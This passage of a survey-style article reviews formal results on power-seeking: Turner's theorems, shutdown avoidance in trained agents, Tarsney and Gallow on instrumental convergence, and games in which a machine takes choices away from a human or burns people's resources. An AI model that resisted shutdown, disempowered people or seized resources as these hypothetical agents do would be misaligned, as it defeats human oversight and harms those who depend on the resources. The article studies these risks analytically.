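P(Z | X) = P(Z | f(X))

If this holds whatever the agent does next, two situations with the same f(X) are equally good for every goal that concerns only Z. A modeller can then divide X into a thousand states or a billion without changing what the agent can achieve. This reason for ignoring the candy wrappers is based on how the world works, and it assumes nothing about the agent's tastes except that its goal concerns distant things. It does not apply to an agent that cares about the wrappers themselves.

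Turner agreed with the criticism. He compared his theorems to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which let mathematicians infer facts about a group's internal structure from the number of its elements. Such results are useful even when we don't know that number, but we also want to find it. Similarly, Turner's theorems derive a tendency to seek power from certain facts about an environment's structure, and an account like Wentworth's might explain which environments have that structure and why. He corrected one point, noting that an agent with distant goals need not care about f(X) at all. For example, an agent that values every outcome equally has no use for money. Turner hoped that a more detailed theory would show which kinds of goals lead agents to seek which kinds of resources.

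Wentworth's proposal was a sketch, and he did not prove that real environments have such summaries. He expected a finished version to agree with POWER about which situations are powerful.

### Practical checks

A modeller who wants to claim that most goals favour some action can test the claim in several ways:

1. Write down the state list before working out which action it favours. Base it on what the agent can observe and do, and on how the environment behaves.
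2. See whether one option makes available everything the other does, as in Tarsney's definition. If so, there is no need to count goals.
3. Repeat the count after splitting some final states and merging others. For each split, ask whether the agent or chance selects among the new states.
4. Look for anything in the state that works as an action log, such as a transcript or a complete physical description. If the result changes when goals ignore it, explain which goals are more realistic.
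5. Check whether the choice is a genuine fork, where the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. At a fork, POWER and optimality probability do not come apart as they did in the story of the two schools. Turner and colleagues think forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.
6. List some goals that people might really give the agent, and report how many are indifferent between the options. Then make the option that is supposed to win slightly slower or more expensive, and see how many of those goals still favour it.

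## Extending the proofs to learned behaviour and general choice problems

The theorems so far are about optimal policies, and they count goals regardless of how an agent might come to have them. Real systems make mistakes, and their goals, if they have any, come from training. Since 2022, researchers have proved similar results for agents that choose imperfectly, for goals that fit an agent's training, and for choice problems with no discount rate.

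### Retargetable decision procedures

The proof for the waiting game relied only on the fact that swapping the rewards of two outcomes can change the agent's choice. An agent can have this property without being optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call it retargetability and prove that it is enough to produce the same tendencies.

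Let p(A | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure picks an outcome from the set A when its parameter is θ (theta). The parameter may be a reward function, but any setting that we can permute will do. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ that reverses every preference for A:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

It follows that at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A. To get a larger majority, we need n permutations that meet three conditions:

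- Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
- The permuted parameters all belong to the set we are counting.
- Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. If k members of an orbit favour A, each of the n permutations turns them into k distinct members that favour B. No two permutations produce the same member, so at least nk members favour B.

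In the waiting game, one of the two permutations swaps candy with chocolate and the other swaps candy with the hug, which gives the four-to-two majority we counted earlier.

Without the third condition, two ways of retargeting don't guarantee a two-to-one majority, as Turner and Tadepalli show with an example like this one. Suppose a procedure takes the candy when the rewards of candy, chocolate and the hug are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and waits for the other three arrangements. Swapping candy's reward with either of the others turns any candy goal into a waiting goal. But there are still only three waiting goals to three candy goals, because each waiting goal comes from two different candy goals.

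They also prove a conjecture from the 2021 paper that if one option contains n copies of another, the larger option is optimal for at least n times as many goals as the smaller one. The same bound holds for any procedure that chooses based only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, provided the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. Their example is a version of Pac-Man that ends in death, a cherry or an apple. The table shows the probability of choosing death when the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

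| How the agent chooses | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 | Goals favouring survival, death, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest utility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| lowest utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 |
| at random, weighted by the exponential of utility | 0.993 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| at random among endings worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2, 0, 4 |

An agent that always does the worst thing by its own standards therefore survives for as many goals as one that does the best. An agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three endings at random also satisfies the definition, and it survives two thirds of the time because it is alive in two of them. These examples show that the theorem is very general, but also that "tends to seek power" overstates what it proves.

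The result therefore depends on the choice of outcomes at least as much as the earlier theorems did. It also requires the procedure's decisions to change with its parameter in the right way. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always picks death, whatever its parameter, because that procedure is not retargetable.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Retargetability is most useful for learned behaviour, because we usually can't calculate which policy a training run will produce. Here θ is the reward function the designers supply, and p is the probability that training produces a policy that reaches a given set of outcomes. We don't have to assume that the trained policy pursues the reward.

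Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. The player has five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. If the agent picks the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to choose *down*. The same is true of a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and settles on the one with the highest estimate.

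This tendency would not keep the player alive. If every first action except *down* were fatal, an agent trained on rewards for individual actions would die for most reward functions, whereas one trained on rewards for later outcomes would mostly go *down*, because a living player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

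The next question is whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. Suppose a reward function assigns a number to every possible screen, and the agent brings about the highest-reward screen it can reach at step 1,000. Many more screens require leaving the room than staying in it, because the player can then reach other rooms and collect more combinations of items and points. Reward functions that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least the ratio of the two numbers of screens, rounded down to a whole number. That ratio is very large, but nearly all these reward functions depend on exact details of the screen, such as the score, that a designer might not care about.

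A more realistic reward function gives a fixed weight to each kind of item. Whether an algorithm is retargetable then depends on how well it explores. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of weights could make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and every item has a different positive weight. An agent that stays in the first room can get a key, and one that leaves can also get a sword. If the agent stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two weights makes it leave for the sword.

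Whatever the positive weights are, an agent that can end up with both items does best by leaving, since a key and a sword are worth more than a key alone. So the swap is needed only for a learner that settles for one item. The weights must also be positive, because if both items had negative weights, the agent would do best empty-handed, and no swap would change that.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better than DQN, is also more retargetable, and that better training methods will generally be more retargetable too. This is plausible, since a training method that can teach an agent only one task isn't very useful. But it is a conjecture, and the analysis of the game is only partly formal. The analysis also concerns what happens when people change the reward function, and designers don't do that by shuffling weights at random.

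### Goals compatible with training

An agent's behaviour in training rules out goals that would have led it to act differently. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only what they call the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited in training.

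Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that faces a new state where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it never visited in training. The agent cannot reach any training state from the new one. They assume that rewards are never negative and the agent is farsighted. Some of the states the agent can reach are *recurrent*, meaning it has a policy that is certain to keep returning to them.

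The proof swaps the reward of shutdown, r, with the reward of a recurrent state, q. Let V be the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted. If the agent is farsighted enough, V is greater than 1. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so shutdown can be optimal only if r is at least Vq, which makes r larger than q unless both are zero. After the swap, the recurrent state is worth Vr and shutdown is worth q, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

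Each recurrent state gives a different swap, and none of the swaps changes the rewards of the training states. With n recurrent states, the theorem about retargetable procedures implies that for every goal that leads the agent to choose shutdown, at least n goals lead it to avoid shutdown. The share of goals that lead it to avoid shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1).

For example, suppose a robot trained in one building is switched on in another, where it can shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there. Entering a room is better than shutting down for at least three quarters of the compatible goals. The share can be much higher because the robot collects the shutdown reward only once. At γ = 0.9, staying in a room yields ten times the discounted reward of a single visit. If the four unseen states have independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best for only one goal in 4,000. If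 the robot instead collected the shutdown reward at every later step, as in the terminal states of earlier sections, shutdown would be best for one goal in four.

Under that second convention, the proof would still work for rooms where the robot can stay, but not for every recurrent state. Suppose the robot can be in a certain room only every other step and earns nothing in between. If shutdown has a reward of 1 and the room has a reward of 0.6, swapping the two rewards gives the room an average of 0.5 per step and shutdown 0.6, so the robot still shuts down.

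The swaps can also fail if the agent could have reached the unseen states during training by acting differently. A large reward in one of those states might then make its training behaviour suboptimal, so the swapped goal would no longer fit the training. The argument is safest when the new situation is completely cut off from the old ones, as with a new level of a game.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal during training. They describe a goal as an internal representation of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, and simplify it to a reward function. This can differ from the reward function used in training, but they assume the agent pursues it competently in the new situation. They don't argue that training produces such agents, and list this among the assumptions that need further work.

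They also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and their conclusions depend mostly on this assumption. Thorstad (2026) objects to it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, using the example of someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes and comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person will very probably not steal it. But if every goal compatible with past experience were equally likely, the person would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems, like people, learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases, so training constrains what they do in states they have not visited.

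A strong objection to Krakovna and Kramar's model is that it ignores what new states have in common with training states. An agent could obey a thousand shutdown requests in training, and the theorem would still apply to the next request if it came in a new state. But suppose the reward depends on a feature that also occurred in training, such as "obeyed a request to shut down". Changing that feature's weight would also change the rewards of training states, so the theorem's swap of rewards might produce a goal that no longer fits the training.

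However, the proof requires only that none of the swapped goals is less likely than the original, not that they are all equally likely. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong feature if two features always occur together in training. This supports the worry that an agent may generalize badly, but it gives us no reason to put the share of dangerous goals at n/(n + 1).

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile this behaviour is. It defines shutdown as entering any of a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave.

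### Power in decision trees

The results so far assume that goals are reward functions over states, whose rewards add up over time. Tarsney replaces the Markov decision process with a decision tree, a finite branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. A goal is any assignment of utilities to these outcomes, and it can depend on a whole course of events if the outcome descriptions include that course. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and notes that this is a substantive assumption about rationality.

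He represents ignorance of the agent's goal by drawing the utilities at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Rearranging the same utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability, no region of possible utilities has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The first condition makes all members of an orbit equally likely, as in Turner and colleagues' counts.

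Suppose the agent chooses between two branches, and we rank one above the other. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. These claims must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

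Tarsney compares the power of two branches by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that each makes available. He considers inclusion, which we used earlier to compare power without counting goals, and three other relations. The last column gives the probability that an agent chooses the more powerful branch in the examples below, if utilities are independent and uniform.

| One branch gives more power if its lotteries | Strongest convergence | Probability in the example |
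|---|---|---|
| include all the other's and at least one more (inclusion) | strict | 3/4 |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction (interiority) | absolute | 1 |
| include all the other's after relabelling, and at least one more (permuted inclusion) | weak | 1/2 |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction after relabelling (permuted interiority) | strict | 7/12 |

For inclusion, suppose one branch leads to candy and the other to a choice between candy and chocolate. Agents that prefer chocolate take the second branch. Agents that prefer candy don't mind which they take, so half of them take the second branch too. If equal numbers of agents prefer candy and chocolate, three quarters of all agents take the second branch.

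To illustrate interiority, suppose one branch gives candy, chocolate or a hug with equal probability. On the other, the agent can pick any outcome and raise its probability to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. If the utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the first branch is worth 0.63 and the second 0.725. Any agent that cares which outcome it gets prefers the second branch. Tarsney points out that such an agent would also take some risk to reach it. In this example, it would accept up to about a 21% chance that the attempt fails and leaves it with the worst outcome.

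With permuted inclusion, which relabels outcomes as Turner and colleagues do, an extra option may only help agents that would have chosen that branch anyway. Tarsney's example has these three lotteries:

| Branch | Candy | Chocolate | Hug |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping candy and chocolate turns the *up* lottery into the first choice on the *down* branch, so *down* gives more power in this sense. But both choices on that branch shift probability from candy to chocolate. An agent that prefers candy goes up, and one that prefers chocolate goes down, so the branches are equally likely. Permuted inclusion therefore guarantees only weak convergence.

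Permuted interiority excludes such cases by requiring that the agent be able to adjust the lottery in every direction. Suppose one branch gives a 60% chance of candy and 20% each of chocolate and a hug. The other starts with a 60% chance of chocolate and 20% each of candy and a hug, but the agent can move ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that loves candy and cares little about the rest still takes the first branch. An agent that values candy and chocolate about equally takes the second because it can adjust the odds, and such agents raise the share choosing the second branch from half to seven in twelve.

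Tarsney uses the same definitions to show why agents would want free information. An agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have before, so learning never removes lotteries from its set. General-purpose resources such as money and energy come close to interiority if they improve an agent's chances whatever it wants, though this is an idealization.

### Options that power cannot rank

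Many pairs of branches don't stand in any of these relations. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all decision trees can be weakly convergent while its strict preferences are strictly convergent. So a numerical measure, such as the highest probability an agent can give to an event, averaged over all events, can't fill the gaps and keep both properties.

His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can either rule out one, leaving an even chance between the other two, or raise the probability of one to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

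| Agent's utilities | Rule out the worst outcome | Raise the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent in the first row mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the agent in the second row wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A distribution over goals can consist almost entirely of either kind of goal and still treat candy, chocolate and hugs alike. So we can't say which branch a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about the distribution.

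We can if we also assume that utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, ruling out the worst is better whenever the middle outcome is worth more than 1/3. Under this assumption, the middle value is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two, so two thirds of agents prefer to rule out the worst. POWER also ranks every state, but only after we choose a distribution over goals. Tarsney's result shows that we can't avoid this choice with a cleverer measure.

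He argues that the ranking is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery that any other position offers. Absolute power is unrealistic, but nearly absolute power is almost as valuable, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly.

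Suppose an agent can gamble on absolute power, and failure leaves it with the worst outcome. If three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, and are equally likely if the agent does nothing, it gambles when its chance of success is above about 48%. If its expected utility without the gamble were already 0.95, it would need a 93% chance. If there were a hundred equally likely outcomes and the agent valued only one, it would gamble at any chance above 1%. So even when an agent could gain near-absolute power, its choice still depends on its goal, though the attraction of power is clear if the alternatives are poor.

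Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, in which even the most powerful people have limited control. Seeking power there carries risks and closes off some desirable options, such as a quiet private life, so convergence may predict relatively little. He also doesn't argue that the goals of future AI systems will resemble random ones.

### Random desires and instrumental divergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers an expected utility maximizer with random goals, which he calls Sia, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assigns a desirability to each *world*, meaning a way everything could turn out. These values are independent across worlds, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same mean.

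Gallow normally includes Sia's own actions in the description of a world, so she may prefer being dead to being alive and idle, or the reverse, even if nothing else differs. He proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either.

With three or more actions, some can still be more likely to come out best. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose the desirability of each world follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma), and P(W) is the probability that an action leads to world W. Before we learn what Sia wants, her expected utility for the action then has a standard deviation of:

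σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

The value of an action with a certain result has a standard deviation of σ. If an action leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, the standard deviation is only 0.71σ, because a good world and a bad one can offset each other. If Sia has one action with a certain result and two with uncertain results, she chooses the first with probability 0.37 and each of the others with probability 0.32. The action with the certain result is also the most likely to be her worst option, since a wider spread raises the chance of both extremes.

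The other biases concern sequences of choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize every day and the game ends when she takes one. If each of ten prizes is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10. This bias towards having more choices later is essentially the result of the waiting game.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires, at least in simple cases. In Gallow's example, she can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping her desires can lead to two possible worlds, and changing them can lead to only one. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the more general claim that an instrumentally rational agent must preserve its goals.

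Gallow stresses that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so, other things being equal, she is much more likely to play than to end the game safely. Gallow also distinguishes being *more likely* to do something from being *likely* to do it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

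The biases can conflict, because a choice that leads to many later choices may also leave more to chance. In a reply to a commenter, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. His assumptions do imply an answer when one option allows only a single plan. That plan has an even chance against any particular rival, so its chance of beating several at once is at most one half. The option with more plans is therefore at least as likely to win, however uncertain their results.

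This no longer holds if both options allow several plans. Suppose one option offers two plans, each with a guaranteed ending, and the other offers ten plans, each of which could lead to any of a huge number of worlds. The ten plans all have close to average value, so Sia takes the first option whenever either of its endings is clearly above average. This happens for about three quarters of her possible desires, even though the other option offers five times as many plans.

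### How far Tarsney and Gallow disagree

Gallow calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false", while Tarsney defends a version of it. Their mathematical results are compatible, and both find that an agent with random goals would in many cases favour having more options. Neither thinks this alone shows that AI is a catastrophic danger.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about which results count as convergence. Gallow grants that power is valuable by definition if it means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, but considers this uninteresting because free birthday candles would be valuable in the same sense, and we don't expect superintelligent machines to collect them. Tarsney replies that elementary results can still matter because they show that agents will sometimes give something up or take risks for power, and because they cover more specific goals such as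 survival and information.

The main formal difference is whether the same outcome can follow from different choices. In the inclusion example, one branch led to candy and the other to a choice between candy and chocolate. Tarsney treats the candy as the same outcome on both branches, so no agent prefers the branch with less power. In Gallow's model, candy without a choice and candy after a choice are different worlds. If the values of these worlds are drawn from the same distribution, the branch with more power is best for two thirds of agents, and the remaining third prefer the branch with less.

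Tarsney's description suits agents that care only about results, while Gallow's suits agents that may also care how those results come about. Tarsney accepts that absolute convergence fails for agents with arbitrary preferences about their own actions. He suspects that weak and strict convergence may still hold because, if we know nothing about an agent, it seems no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it.

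Real goals are likely to violate both sets of assumptions about random goals. Gallow assumes that the values of different worlds are independent, but an agent that wants paperclips will assign similar values to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips. If every good plan for making paperclips starts with getting more steel, all these plans become attractive together. An agent trained to value a quiet shutdown may likewise dislike thousands of plans for one shared reason. The number of available plans is then a poor guide to what the agent will do, and we need to know which features of the world it values.

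## When one agent's pursuit of its goal reduces what another can achieve

The theorems about POWER describe a single agent, so they don't settle whether an agent that gains options takes them from others, creates them for everyone or leaves other people unaffected. In 2021, Turner and colleagues conjectured that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower others. The experiments they could cite involved agents that change a person's power on purpose, unlike an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. In those experiments, an agent that minimizes someone's empowerment acts like an opponent, and one that maximizes it is helpful.

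The weak claim, that an agent optimizing X makes Y harder for other people to optimize, therefore needs a further argument about how the agent's options affect other people's.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner had already conjectured in a 2020 blog post, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". Here, a goal is aligned if all the policies that stay optimal for it as the agent becomes more farsighted do what we want. An event is a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike, for example, is a catastrophe for nearly everyone, whatever their goals. Like the weak claim, the conjecture is therefore about attainable utility, but the loss it describes is close to total.

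Turner argued that people's long-term prospects remain good as long as they keep control over the future. Much of what they value adds up over time and space, so a disaster in one place usually leaves them able to improve things elsewhere. He also argued that an agent realistically has a reason to take this control away only if it needs power for its own goal. He illustrated the resulting conflict with two imagined agents, Ogre and Giant, that each want as much power as possible for themselves. Their reward functions are identical, but each could gain by dethroning the other, just as two agents that each want to drink coffee will compete for the coffee. Most agents don't want power for its own sake, but Turner thought the same competition for resources would usually arise, a step that doesn't follow from the theorems about a single agent.

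One commenter objected that people would lose control even in the best case, in which a friendly AI takes over. Turner replied that a powerful agent that helps you get what you want does not destroy your ability to get it. This is reasonable if we count what people can achieve with the agent's help, but even the friendly AI has disempowered them if we count only what they could achieve against its wishes.

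Another commenter, Joe Collman, pointed out that the conjecture has a weak and a strong reading, which are separate from the weak and strong claims about Y. He compared the weak reading to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen. This is true, but other conditions there would kill them even if they had oxygen. Likewise, on the weak reading, power-seeking makes unaligned goals catastrophic, but something else might do so in its absence. On the strong reading, if a goal that isn't evil has a catastrophic optimal policy, then power-seeking is the reason. Turner intended the strong reading. Collman worried that people would accept the weak one and then draw conclusions that require the strong one.

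The difference matters for attainable utility preservation, the method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Removing the incentive to gain power would prevent most of these catastrophes if the strong reading is correct, but might prevent few of them if only the weak reading is. However, Collman's formulation of the strong reading is conditional, so we can't infer from it how many unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies.

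Turner allowed for exceptions to his conjecture. A goal is unaligned but harmless if its only optimal policy is to do nothing. An AI that mismanages a power grid could set off a nuclear war without seeking power. He also restricted the conjecture to the real world and similarly complex environments with several agents, since an AI that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly is not dangerous.

### Two agents and three outcomes

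A small game makes the connection precise. A human and a machine share three possible final outcomes: candy, chocolate and a hug. Each outcome has a reward X for the machine and a reward Y for the human, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In each outcome, the two rewards are identical with probability ρ (rho) and otherwise independent. The goals are unrelated when ρ is 0 and the same when ρ is 1.

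The machine can leave the choice to the human or fix the outcome first. If the human chooses last, they pick the outcome with the highest Y reward, which has a mean of 3/4. With probability ρ, the machine's reward for that outcome is the same number. Otherwise it is unrelated and has a mean of 1/2. The machine therefore expects:

ρ × 3/4 + (1 − ρ) × 1/2 = 1/2 + ρ/4

If the machine fixes the outcome first, the roles are reversed.

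| Who decides | Machine's expected X | Human's expected Y |
|---|---|---|
| the human chooses last | 1/2 + ρ/4 | 3/4 |
| the machine fixes the outcome first | 3/4 | 1/2 + ρ/4 |
| change if the machine decides | +(1 − ρ)/4 | −(1 − ρ)/4 |

In the earlier calculation with a single optimizer, attainable Y fell because the agent settled on an outcome. Here it falls because the human loses the ability to choose. The machine has a reason to take that ability away, since the human would often choose an outcome that is worse for X. On average, the machine gains exactly as much as the human loses.

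The machine's gain from acting first and the human's loss both shrink as their goals become more similar. With three outcomes, each is 0.25 when the goals are unrelated and 0.025 when ρ = 0.9. If acting first also reduces the machine's reward by more than this gain on average, for instance because people resist, the machine does better to leave the choice to the human. With n outcomes, the gain and the loss are each (1 − ρ)(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)), which grows with n but never exceeds (1 − ρ)/2. This limit assumes uniformly distributed rewards. The human can lose much more when good outcomes are rare, as in the earlier example with 100 outcomes.

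Goals can also be opposed, as in a constant-sum game such as chess, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In a research project mentored by Turner, Stavrianos extended POWER to several agents. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports that the project proved POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, which means roughly that when one player gains POWER, less is left for the others. The follow-up also mentions a partial result in the opposite direction for games where all players receive the same payoff, and hypothesizes a general relationship between scarcity and how well the players' goals are aligned.

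In our game, the relationship is linear. If Y is always 1 − X, the machine's expected payoff is 1/4 when the human chooses last and 3/4 when the machine fixes the outcome. The gain of 1/2 matches the formula at ρ = −1. In richer games, the relationship need not be linear.

So far we have assumed that the human always makes the best choice for Y. If they do so only with probability q and otherwise pick at random, their average Y is 1/2 + q/4. If the machine fixes the outcome, their average Y is 1/2 + ρ/4, which is higher whenever ρ is greater than q. For example, with ρ = 0.8 and q = 0.5, actual Y rises from 0.625 to 0.7, while attainable Y falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The weak claim is then true because the human has lost control, but the strong claim is false because they are better off.

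The human's mistakes also give the machine more reason to take over. Its gain from fixing the outcome is now (1 − qρ)/4. Even if the goals are identical, this gain is positive unless the human never makes a mistake. A machine that shares people's goal may therefore still take decisions away from them, though in this game that won't leave them worse off as measured by Y.

### The open door

The weak claim can also fail completely. Suppose the human is in a room with one possible final outcome, and two more are beyond a closed door that only the machine can open. If each outcome's Y reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], the human's attainable utility is 1/2 on average. The machine's goal is to get coffee from the other side, so it opens the door. It leaves the door open because closing it would take time and wouldn't bring any more coffee. The human can now choose among three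 outcomes, which raises their average attainable utility to 3/4.

A machine can pursue X as well as possible and still make Y easier for a human to optimize, so nobody can prove that optimizing one objective always makes an unrelated one harder for other people. For example, a mining company that builds a road to its mine may give farmers and hikers access to the whole valley.

But suppose there is now a probability p that the human comes through the door and drinks the coffee. Closing the door delays the machine by one step, so the coffee is worth γ if it closes the door and 1 − p if it doesn't. It closes the door when γ is greater than 1 − p, the same condition as for Russell's robot with a button that takes a step to press. If the machine closes the door, the human's attainable utility is 1/2 again. They are no worse off than at the start, but if the door had been open before the machine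 arrived, they would have lost two of their three outcomes.

### Conditions for conflict

The machine's actions can reduce what the human can achieve only if they affect something the human depends on, such as land, energy or a door. If the machine's actions don't change which states the human can reach or how good those states are for Y, the human's attainable utility is the same whatever the machine's goal is. Sharing a resource reduces what the human can achieve only if the resource is limited in some way, like a plot of land that two people can't both build on. A web page isn't limited in this way, since two people can read it at once.

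The effects also have to last. Suppose the machine borrows a tool for k steps and then puts everything back. The human can wait and then carry out their original plan. If rewards are between 0 and 1, their attainable utility therefore falls by at most 1 − γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this is about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. A farsighted human loses little from a short interruption but may lose everything if the machine destroys the tool.

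These two conditions are enough for accidental harm. A machine that burns the last of the firewood to keep warm leaves less for the human, even if the human could never affect X. The machine has a reason to restrict the human deliberately only if the human can also disturb X. In the three-outcome game, the human's choice determined the machine's reward. In the door example, the human might have drunk the coffee, and if p had been zero, closing the door would only have wasted time.

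These conditions help identify where conflict could occur, but even when they all hold, whether it does depends on the agents' goals. Two friends cooking dinner in a small kitchen share limited space, make lasting changes and can easily ruin each other's dishes, but they may not conflict because they want the same meal.

A powerful agent with large-scale goals would probably meet these conditions on Earth, because it would use the same land and energy as people, and people might try to switch it off. That is a judgement about the world, and it is much less plausible for a program that plays chess on its own computer.

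### Resources from a region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to test whether an agent that is indifferent to people would leave them alone. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter, technologies and the means to reach distant regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

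An agent is indifferent to a region if all the region's states are worth the same to it. It may still act there if it can find a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions that pays for itself and yields extra resources. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later produce more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves unused, then at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
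- If those extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
- The second result still holds for an agent that cares about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state can make to its utility.

The proofs are short. An indifferent agent values the region the same whatever happens to it. A plan that takes nothing from the region can do no better elsewhere than the best result possible without the region's resources. Any plan that uses those resources to exceed that result is therefore better overall for the agent.

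In the Bit Universe example, each region is a row of symbols. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it may give the regions different weights.

Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and want to keep it that way. The agent gives a weight of 0 to their region and a weight of 1 to another region, which reads 0000.

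| What the agent does | People's region | Other region | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the people's region alone | 0110 | 11XX | 2 |
| burns the people's region for energy | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |

An optimal agent burns the people's region. Giving each 1 in the region a weight of 0.1 wouldn't save it, because the region could then add at most 0.4 to the agent's utility, while burning it adds 2 elsewhere. Even an agent that valued both regions equally wouldn't value the particular arrangement the people want, so it would spoil the pattern by burning both of the region's 0s or turning them into 1s.

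The physicist Frank Tipler argued that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can collect resources from both space and Earth. It would spare Earth only if taking the resources there used up more than it gained. They consider this unlikely, since a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Their reply works in the model because the agent acts in every region at once and only the final states count, so delays don't matter. But an agent with limited time or attention might reasonably ignore a region that offers a small return.

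They respond similarly to writers who expected advanced AI to cooperate because trade is useful for almost any goal. In the model, the agent trades with people as long as this brings in more than taking their resources by force. Cooperation therefore depends on people being strong enough that the agent would gain less by force than by trade.

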